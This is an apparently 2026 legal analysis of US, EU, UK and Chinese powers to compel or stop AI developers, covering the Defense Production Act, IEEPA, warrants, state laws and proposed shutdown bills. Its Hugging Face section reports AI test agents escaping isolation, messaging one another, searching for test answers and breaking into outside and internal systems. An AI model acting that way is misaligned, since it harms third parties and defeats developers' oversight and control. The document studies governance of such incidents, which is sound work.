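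A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is much harder to classify. The government would say it wanted the same model on different terms, and it could rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Anthropic would say its limits are part of the service and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them. A regulation lets companies reject a priority order from a buyer who will not accept their regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government, and he cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who considered neither side's argument "a slam dunk".

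Anthropic presented evidence that the limits in its military policy were purely contractual and that it could not enforce them by technical means. This helped the company against the designation but would have hurt it here because, if so, removing the limits would not change the product. Anthropic's best answer would probably be that allocation means deciding who gets a limited supply. Officials have barely used the power since the Korean War, when they rationed copper and aluminum, and a power to ration metals does not obviously include a power to rewrite the seller's contract. An American court applying the major questions doctrine might well agree.

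The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks. Rozenshtein thinks this looks much more like a demand for a new product. The agencies and outside experts have disagreed for years about whether the act lets the government demand one. The Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, read the act broadly enough that a company might have to accept contracts for things it does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law", which it is not. The usual regulation supports Baker, since it lets a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

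The government has some arguments for the broad view. The Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and Anthropic already made special Claude Gov models for national security users, so it could not easily claim that custom models were outside its business. In the nearest precedent, from 2016, a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. That ruling only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI was relying on a general procedural law, whereas the act explicitly allows some compulsion. Anthropic could also argue that training a model expresses the company's values, so forcing it to retrain Claude would be compelled speech, but no court has settled that question.

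An order to retrain would also have been hard to enforce, because officials would have struggled to check whether Anthropic's researchers had done the work well. The Pentagon later told Lin that it feared Anthropic might deliver a corrupted update. That fear would be much more reasonable if Anthropic's staff were being forced to do the work.

It is unclear why Hegseth dropped the threat. He may have doubted that he had the authority, or he may have preferred to make an example of the company. He also had less need to compel Anthropic because competitors, including Elon Musk's xAI for classified work, had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Without an internal document from that week, nobody can say that the law stopped him. The threat's credibility did matter. Refusing an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge for a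 temporary block, which it might have got within days. Anthropic refused despite the threat, and the government never got unrestricted Claude, although Baker had observed that potential authority can be enough leverage without anybody invoking it.

### The reporting order of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden had used a gentler power in the act on AI companies, the Title VII authority to gather information. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

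Many Republicans called this overreach, and their objection has some force. The information power exists to help officials administer the act and assess whether American industry can support national defense, while Biden's order mostly concerned the safety of commercial products that the military had not ordered. A defender could answer that officials cannot judge what AI contributes to defense, or threatens, without knowing what the models can do. The act's wording is broad enough to make that answer reasonable, so Biden probably stretched the act's purpose more than its text.

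Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The power remained in the act, so a president could impose new reporting duties without asking Congress. Rozenshtein notes that the precedent both hurts and helps Anthropic. The company would find it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but requiring a company to submit reports is very different from requiring it to build something.

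### Using a production law to stop production

No clause of the act lets the president order a company to stop making or offering a product, but the allocation power could have that effect indirectly. When officials rationed copper during the Korean War, a civilian factory that got none had to stop making copper products. In an AI emergency, the president could end a training run by allocating the developer's chips or data centers to other users, or by placing enough priority orders to use all their capacity.

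Taking the chips would be legally difficult because officials would be doing it to leave them idle, or at least to keep them from the developer. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes an additional condition that the act sets for controlling the civilian distribution of a material. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs in other ways would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause real hardship. The most advanced chips might pass this test if the military needed them. A wish to keep them from one laboratory would not be enough, and a judge who compared the stated reason with the timing, as Lin did, would probably notice if that was the real motive.

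The government could respond that preventing an attack by a dangerous model promotes national defense, which is the act's stated goal. Presidents have interpreted that goal broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". But companies that receive subsidies have no reason to sue, so these uses show little about what a court would allow if a company did sue. A halt under the act would therefore rest on an improvised legal theory, probably a weaker one than that behind the export order, since officials would have to present a halt as a form of supply. It would also fail to stop a model that could run on a modest number of computers, unless officials took all of them.

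### Expiry dates and the DPA Modernization Act

The February threat would have had no legal force a few months earlier. Most of the act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed them, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. Congress later revived them, and in December 2025 it extended them from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill that became law on 2 September extended them again, to 11 December 2026, as its text in the Congressional Record (2026) shows. The administration was still using the act in October, when it announced up to $150 million to expand oil refining, storage and transport, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

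Such short extensions are a strange basis for an emergency power. A president who needed to prioritize an AI order during a lapse would have to wait for Congress, and a company facing a doubtful order might try to hold out until the power expired.

The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the powers until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, though no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. Under current law, the president can use Title I whenever he considers it necessary for national defense. The bill would let him use it only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A version filed as an amendment in June would also limit any control over the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (House Rules Committee, 2026).

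The emergency requirement would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because a disagreement over contract terms is not obviously a national emergency. But Trump could still have declared one himself. The bill's changes to Title I also would not settle the hardest questions about AI, such as whether officials may remove the limits from a company's contract or make it build a different model.

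## Who could have ordered a stop when an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models and data. Hugging Face drove the agents out, and six days later OpenAI began shutting down the tests. No official is known to have ordered either company to do anything. If OpenAI had refused to stop, officials would have struggled to find a federal power that clearly let them halt an unreleased model running on a company's own machines. Their best option would probably have been an ordinary search warrant.

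### What each company knew

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to see their full abilities, and relied on isolating the models from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around this isolation, left messages for one another, and searched online for the answers to their test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity.

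OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June an alert reached on-call staff, who decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

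The breach then unfolded as follows:

- **8 to 10 July:** The agents got back online, broke into an application on another company's cloud platform and found working Hugging Face credentials.
- **11 to 13 July:** They broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. Its monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose.
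- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test runs.
- **20 and 21 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, contacted Hugging Face and made its role public.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the agents on Hugging Face's systems. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI made its discovery three days after Hugging Face published its own account. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites two people who said OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after that account appeared. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any, and the company's later timeline agrees with the article's main dates.

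Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. Only OpenAI could stop them at the source, and it did not know it needed to. The model kept running on OpenAI's machines, and between 13 and 19 July its agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster.

### The government's part

Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it, according to Reuters' source. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). When journalists asked President Trump about AI controls the following week, he said of the people running the companies, "I don't want to restrict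 them from doing great work here" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*).

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing. In the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the agents in real time. They did not demand documents or ask the company to stop anything.

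More legal authority would not have helped officials stop the agent in July. Even with full legal power, they could not have ordered a stop between 11 and 13 July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. By the time officials knew, OpenAI had begun stopping the runs itself. Nothing on the public record suggests that officials looked for a legal power and failed to find one, as the CDC did over evictions in 2021.

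They lacked information, and they may lack it again. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site. OpenAI did not disclose this and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. Congress has passed no law that defines an AI incident or says who must report one. The final text of the White House's voluntary framework had no process for public reporting either, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

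Officials could also have pressured OpenAI informally, because the company was seeking government approval that month to release its most powerful model (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). A telephone call would probably have been enough to make the company stop.

### If OpenAI had refused

OpenAI did more than anyone is known to have asked. It locked away the research model, paused a type of training on its newest models, and was still holding back its largest planned training run of that type in late August. Suppose instead that on 21 July it had told officials everything but refused to turn the model off, perhaps because it believed it had fixed the problem and feared losing months of research.

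Commerce's export theory from June would hardly have helped officials, since an unreleased model has no foreign users to cut off. The Defense Production Act has no clause for stopping production. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. Officials would have had to look for authority in laws written for other purposes.

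OpenAI's research model would have been easy to shut down in one respect, because it had never left the company. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that a power to order a shutdown works fully only for models that a company keeps on servers it controls, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. But the model's agents had used accounts on outside services to relay traffic and store data, so a complete order would also have had to cover cleaning up those accounts.

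### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) looks promising because it lets a president who has declared an emergency "direct and compel" as well as "prevent or prohibit". On paper, he can both order action and halt it. He can also act very fast. In 2025 Trump raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent less than a week after imposing it, and to 125 percent the next day, as the Supreme Court recounted in the tariff case.

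However, the threat must come mainly from abroad, and an American company's model attacking from American machines is a domestic threat. A national emergency over malicious cyber activity has been in force since 2015, but LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 survey by a legal research group, shows that it covers only activity that comes from abroad or is directed by people abroad. A president could declare a new emergency on the ground that foreign spies might steal the model. That would support an order to guard the model better, but it would be a weak basis for an order to turn it off.

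The act's other condition is a foreign interest in the property. Government lawyers might argue that the company's foreign shareholders meet it, but if that were enough, the act would cover most large American companies, and a judge would probably be reluctant to accept so broad a reading.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling has a limited effect on this plan because it narrowed the word "regulate" in IEEPA but not "prohibit". However, the ruling's official summary describes the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a test inside a company's own data center is not foreign commerce. Three justices also gave weight to the fact that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century. The nearest AI precedent, President Biden's 2023 order, concerned foreigners, as the act requires. It relied on IEEPA to make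 cloud companies identify foreign customers who might train powerful models.

IEEPA's exception for informational materials matters less in a case like this than the attention it has received would suggest. It protects the import and export of information "regardless of format or medium of transmission", including phonograph records and news wire feeds (U.S. Code). The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order treats the exception as a safeguard for free access to information, and Legion LegalTech relied on it in its June lawsuit, according to War on the Rocks. LawAI considers it unclear whether sending a model's weights abroad would qualify. But a company that keeps its model to itself is neither importing nor exporting it. The exception would matter if the president tried to stop the company from publishing the model or selling access overseas.

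An order with a weak legal basis could still be useful. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A judge might be less willing to leave in place an order that shut down one company's research. But if the company obeyed in the meantime, a week-long emergency could easily be over before any court ruled.

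### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch, and people sometimes call it one. Once the president proclaims a war or national emergency, subsection (c) lets him shut down or take over radio stations, as well as any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

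Computers emit radiation in that range. LawAI thinks the definition could arguably cover most servers used for AI, at least if they run systems that can aid navigation. But Congress was evidently thinking of radio beacons that might guide enemy aircraft, and LawAI itself calls using the law this way "completely unprecedented" and unlikely.

Subsection (d) fits better because it lets the president close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control. Disconnecting a data center from the outside world would stop agents from attacking other companies, which might be all that officials wanted, though it would not turn the model off. But this power requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war involving the United States, and an accident during a software test is neither. Officials would also have to argue that a private data center is a wire communication facility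 and not merely a customer of one.

The president could issue either order within hours. The company would argue that he had misread the statute, and that under the major questions doctrine a law about radio and telephone lines does not clearly cover AI. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (May 2026) considered IEEPA and the Communications Act as grounds for compulsory testing of new models, but quickly dismissed both as stretches that courts would be unlikely to accept. An emergency halt is a more sympathetic case than routine testing, but it would rest on the same statutory text.

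They also describe a power that is easier to use, though it helps the victims and does not affect the model. If a significant cyber incident seems imminent, the federal cybersecurity agency can draw on a response fund to pay for threat hunting, technical repairs and network protection. This could have helped Hugging Face in July, when the leading commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests to analyze the attack. It had to investigate with a freely downloadable model on its own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

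### Warrants and injunctions

Criminal law has a major advantage over the emergency statutes because it already prohibits breaking into computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization.

Prosecutors would have found it hard to charge OpenAI over the events of 11 July, because the crime requires intent and no employee had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A company would look much more like an intentional intruder if it knew its agents were breaking into other people's systems and refused to stop them. Its lawyers could still argue that failing to switch off a program is not the same as accessing a computer.

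Prosecutors would not have to win that argument to get a search warrant. A magistrate judge needs only probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred and that the place contains evidence of it or property used to commit it. The judge can decide within hours, by telephone if necessary, without hearing from the company first. Agents could then enter the data center and take the servers. In April 2021 the FBI used warrants more boldly, to delete hackers' code from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's e-mail software without first telling the owners. But intruders had planted that code, and deleting it did not disable anything the owners were using.

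Seizing a frontier model's hardware would be far more complicated. The model might run on thousands of chips alongside unrelated work, and officials would need engineers to tell them which machines to take. The company could ask a judge to return its property, but by then the machines would already be off. It would probably argue that the warrant was too broad, or that officials had used a tool for collecting evidence to close a laboratory. Both are decent arguments.

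A warrant also depends on a crime, so it would not cover a model that had shown frightening abilities in a test but had not attacked anyone, which is when an early halt would do the most good.

Hugging Face itself clearly had the right to go to court. The computer-crime statute lets a victim who has suffered losses sue for an injunction, and a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so. If OpenAI had defied the order, the judge could have fined it for contempt. But the order would probably have been narrow, because a judge would readily order a company to keep its agents out of Hugging Face's systems but would want much more evidence before ordering it to shut down the model.

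The federal government has a less direct route to an injunction. A statute lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an ongoing fraud, and prosecutors have used it against networks of hijacked computers. To use it here, they would have to present the break-in as a fraud. They could also cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike because the government had an interest in keeping trade and the mails moving. No one knows how far modern judges would extend that case. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices and has obtained settlements in which companies deleted models built on illegally collected data. LawAI considers this power a possible stopgap, but the commission has mostly used it to protect consumers and works case by case.

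### The president's inherent power

If no statute authorized a halt, the president could rely on the Constitution alone, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. The president would have a better case than Truman in one respect, because Congress has never said who may stop a private AI model. A halt would probably fall in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight", where the president's power depends heavily on the urgency of events.

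How much it counted would depend on what the model was doing. Justice Burton left the question open for an imminent attack, and agents that were disabling hospitals or power stations would come close to that. The July agents were stealing the answers to a test, which few judges would consider a national catastrophe, though it was an alarming sign of things to come.

In the tariff case, the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. The company would surely quote this concession, but it proves little because the Constitution expressly gives the taxing power to Congress. Future votes in Congress might matter more. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If Congress voted down such a bill, a challenger could cite the vote as Justice Black cited Congress's rejection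 of a seizure proposal in 1947.

An order of this kind takes effect as soon as the president signs it, if the company complies. The steel companies complied, but a company that had already refused a request might not. Without a statute that made disobedience a crime, officials would need a court order or physical force to make the company stop.

### Three state laws

State laws are the only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises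 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These are duties to disclose, and none of them gives a government the power to order a model stopped. In California, breaking the rules carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general has to sue for. A company could file its report on time and keep its model running.

Axios reported that the state laws would not have covered what happened at Hugging Face. California's definitions suggest why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the agents' behavior qualified. Even if it did, OpenAI made its role public within two days of the alert,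 well before a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired.

California's general emergency law might be more useful than SB 53. It lets the governor commandeer private property in a state of emergency, and it lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of such an emergency. But a test that goes wrong is not obviously terrorism, and the machines might be in another state.

OpenAI's new internal rules work much faster than any of these laws. When its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Based on its own tests after the event, OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A better alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June.

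### A request to pause cryptography research

Governments can also ask companies to stop. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in methods for protecting data.

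On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The restriction resembles part of what the NSA reportedly wanted, so the companies may have compromised with the agency. They may also have had their own reasons, since no responsible company would want such findings to circulate freely.

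The NSA had little choice but to ask, because it gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems but has no general power over private research. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, which would not normally include a company's own discoveries. An order against publication would also face First Amendment objections. LawAI notes that in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The NSA had faced the same problem earlier, when academics began serious work on codes. In 1981, a group of scholars and officials settled on a system in which researchers could voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication.

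A pause in research is a larger favor than the 13-day delay that OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6. That delay applied to one finished product, which OpenAI could expect to sell afterwards. A research pause has no natural end, and competitors who never received the request can keep working. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but she opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

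## Shutdown powers written in advance: aviation, the EU's AI law and the American bills

An advance shutdown power is a legal power, enacted before any emergency, to order an AI system stopped. The United States had no such power over AI models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though it has had a similar power over aircraft for decades. The European Union's power over AI models took effect three weeks after the breach. Several American bills and a plan in California would create others.

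### Grounding aircraft in 2001 and 2019

Under 49 U.S.C. 40103, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides who may use American airspace. Its administrator may also issue orders immediately and without notice under 49 U.S.C. 46105 if he "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety. An airline or manufacturer has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review such an order, which stays in force unless the court suspends it.

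On 11 September 2001 the first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. About 40 minutes later, the FAA's command center stopped all takeoffs in the country. At about 9:45, after another plane had hit the Pentagon, the center's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and it was Sliney's first day in the job. The 9/11 Commission found that about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and the sky was clear of civilian traffic soon after noon. Sliney did not need to look for a statute, because directing aircraft was the center's daily work. Airlines began flying again on 13 September, and later that month Congress set aside $5 billion to compensate them.

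The FAA was much slower to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, FAA staff estimated that the design flaw might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed, as House investigators later revealed. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day and the EU the day after that, but the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, said his agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes. The order lasted 20 months.

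The FAA had the same legal power in December 2018 as in March 2019. It held back in December because it did not think the evidence was sufficient, and perhaps because it was reluctant to ground a leading American product. It moved faster when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, grounding about 170 planes within a day.

The FAA also knows far more about aircraft than any government knows about AI models. It certifies every design, airlines must report serious faults, and investigators recover flight recorders after a crash. An AI regulator with the same emergency power but without similar information would often have little evidence to act on.

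### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, like the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. The power began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties it helps to enforce. The usual route to an order has four steps:

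1. A panel of independent scientists warns the Commission about a model, or the Commission demands documents from the provider under Article 91.
2. If the documents are insufficient, or the model may pose a risk across the EU, the Commission's AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It may demand access to the source code.
3. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
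4. The Commission states its grounds and gives the provider at least ten working days to respond before it decides.

The Commission can skip much of this in an emergency. Article 93 requires a worrying test result before the Commission can demand measures to reduce an EU-wide risk, but a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases the Commission may act first and hear the provider afterwards. On paper, it could order a recall within days, but it would have trouble persuading the EU's judges that recalling a major model without testing it was proportionate.

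Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mostly about delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI. As proposed, it did not change Article 93. The Commission does not appear to have used the power in its first four months.

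The power has two large gaps. It covers only the European market, so an American company could comply by blocking European users while still running the model everywhere else. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach would probably have been outside Article 93, even if OpenAI had run it in Europe.

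Italy had already used a different law to stop a chatbot quickly. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, using an urgent procedure under EU privacy law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The regulator had objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and to its lack of age checks, not to what the model could do, so a privacy order would be of little use against a dangerous model that handled data properly.

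### Britain and China

Britain has no shutdown power written for AI. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, ministers can have the telecoms regulator order a network or communications provider to suspend service, for national security or public safety. That might cut a data center's connection, but it would not turn a model off. Ministers could also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, which they chose not to use during Covid-19. In September 2026, the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title comes from the argument that Britain would be at the mercy of American systems anyway. That argument is fair for models running abroad, but it does not justify having no power over those running in Britain.

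Chinese regulators have a clearer power. Under rules in force since August 2023, they can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules do not apply to developers who offer nothing to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory's internal model falls outside them too. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network traffic in a particular region during a major security incident, with the cabinet's approval. Chinese officials probably rely less on the written rules than Western officials would have to.

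### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act giving the secretary of homeland security new powers, which the secretary would use through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

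The bill's thresholds would limit it to a few companies. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. An operator is covered only if it offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary would update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

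Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that one had occurred. The definition has four parts:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
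- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending one account to shutting the model down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would verify compliance through audits or inspections.

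A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill leaves open whether that court could suspend the order while it considers the case, though appeals courts normally can.

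A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. If it earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from its model, it would still take in more each day than the maximum fine. The secretary also could not impose the fine without a hearing. In an emergency, the attorney general's power to sue would probably be more useful, because a judge could order the company to comply and hold its managers in contempt if they refused.

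The bill mainly creates a halt power. Its list of actions does not mention training, so a company could shut off its current model and keep building the next one. The secretary might argue that the list only gives examples, since an order "may include" those actions. But a court applying the major questions doctrine would probably want Congress to have mentioned training before letting an official stop it.

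### Why the bill might not have covered the July breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented it as a response to the breach and to the June export order against Anthropic. The bill's wording fits neither event well. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

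Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking skills when they escaped. The government could argue that the break-in happened outside the test, on another company's servers. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the incident isn't covered.

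Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others. OpenAI had never offered anyone the research model responsible for most of the breach. Some of the other models in the test were products, so an order might have covered those but left the research model running.

The secretary could fix the second problem by rule, because the bill allows updates to the definitions of covered companies and technology. It does not allow updates to the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers would test less honestly if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that stay contained and drop it for any test that affects someone else's computers.

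The June order would have been at least as hard to justify under this bill, because the model that Amazon's researchers jailbroke had not resisted shutdown or caused mass harm. The bill mentions credible risk only in a passage on the technical controls that companies might have to build, although supporters say it lets the government act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model before it did anything would still have to improvise a legal basis.

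### California and the other bills in Congress

California's recommendations would cover more stages of a model's development and use. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike H.R. 9917, the recommendations would give the state information about unreleased models like the one in July, because testing would begin during training.

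These are recommendations, not a bill, and their effect will depend on how lawmakers define an emergency and whom they allow to declare one. Governor Gavin Newsom released them on 18 November, less than two months before leaving office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

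In 2024 the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. Newsom's new plan goes further on shutdowns because the state itself could order one.

California has an unusual advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, where state officials can serve an order on the people who run the models. But the companies' servers and most of their users are elsewhere, and a company would surely argue that one state may not turn off a service for the whole country. Congress could also take away the state's power to order a shutdown.

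The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could do part of that. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Even if that left California free to order a shutdown, it could cut off the information the state would need to decide when to order one. In a summary published on 19 November, Trahan said stricter state laws would survive, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

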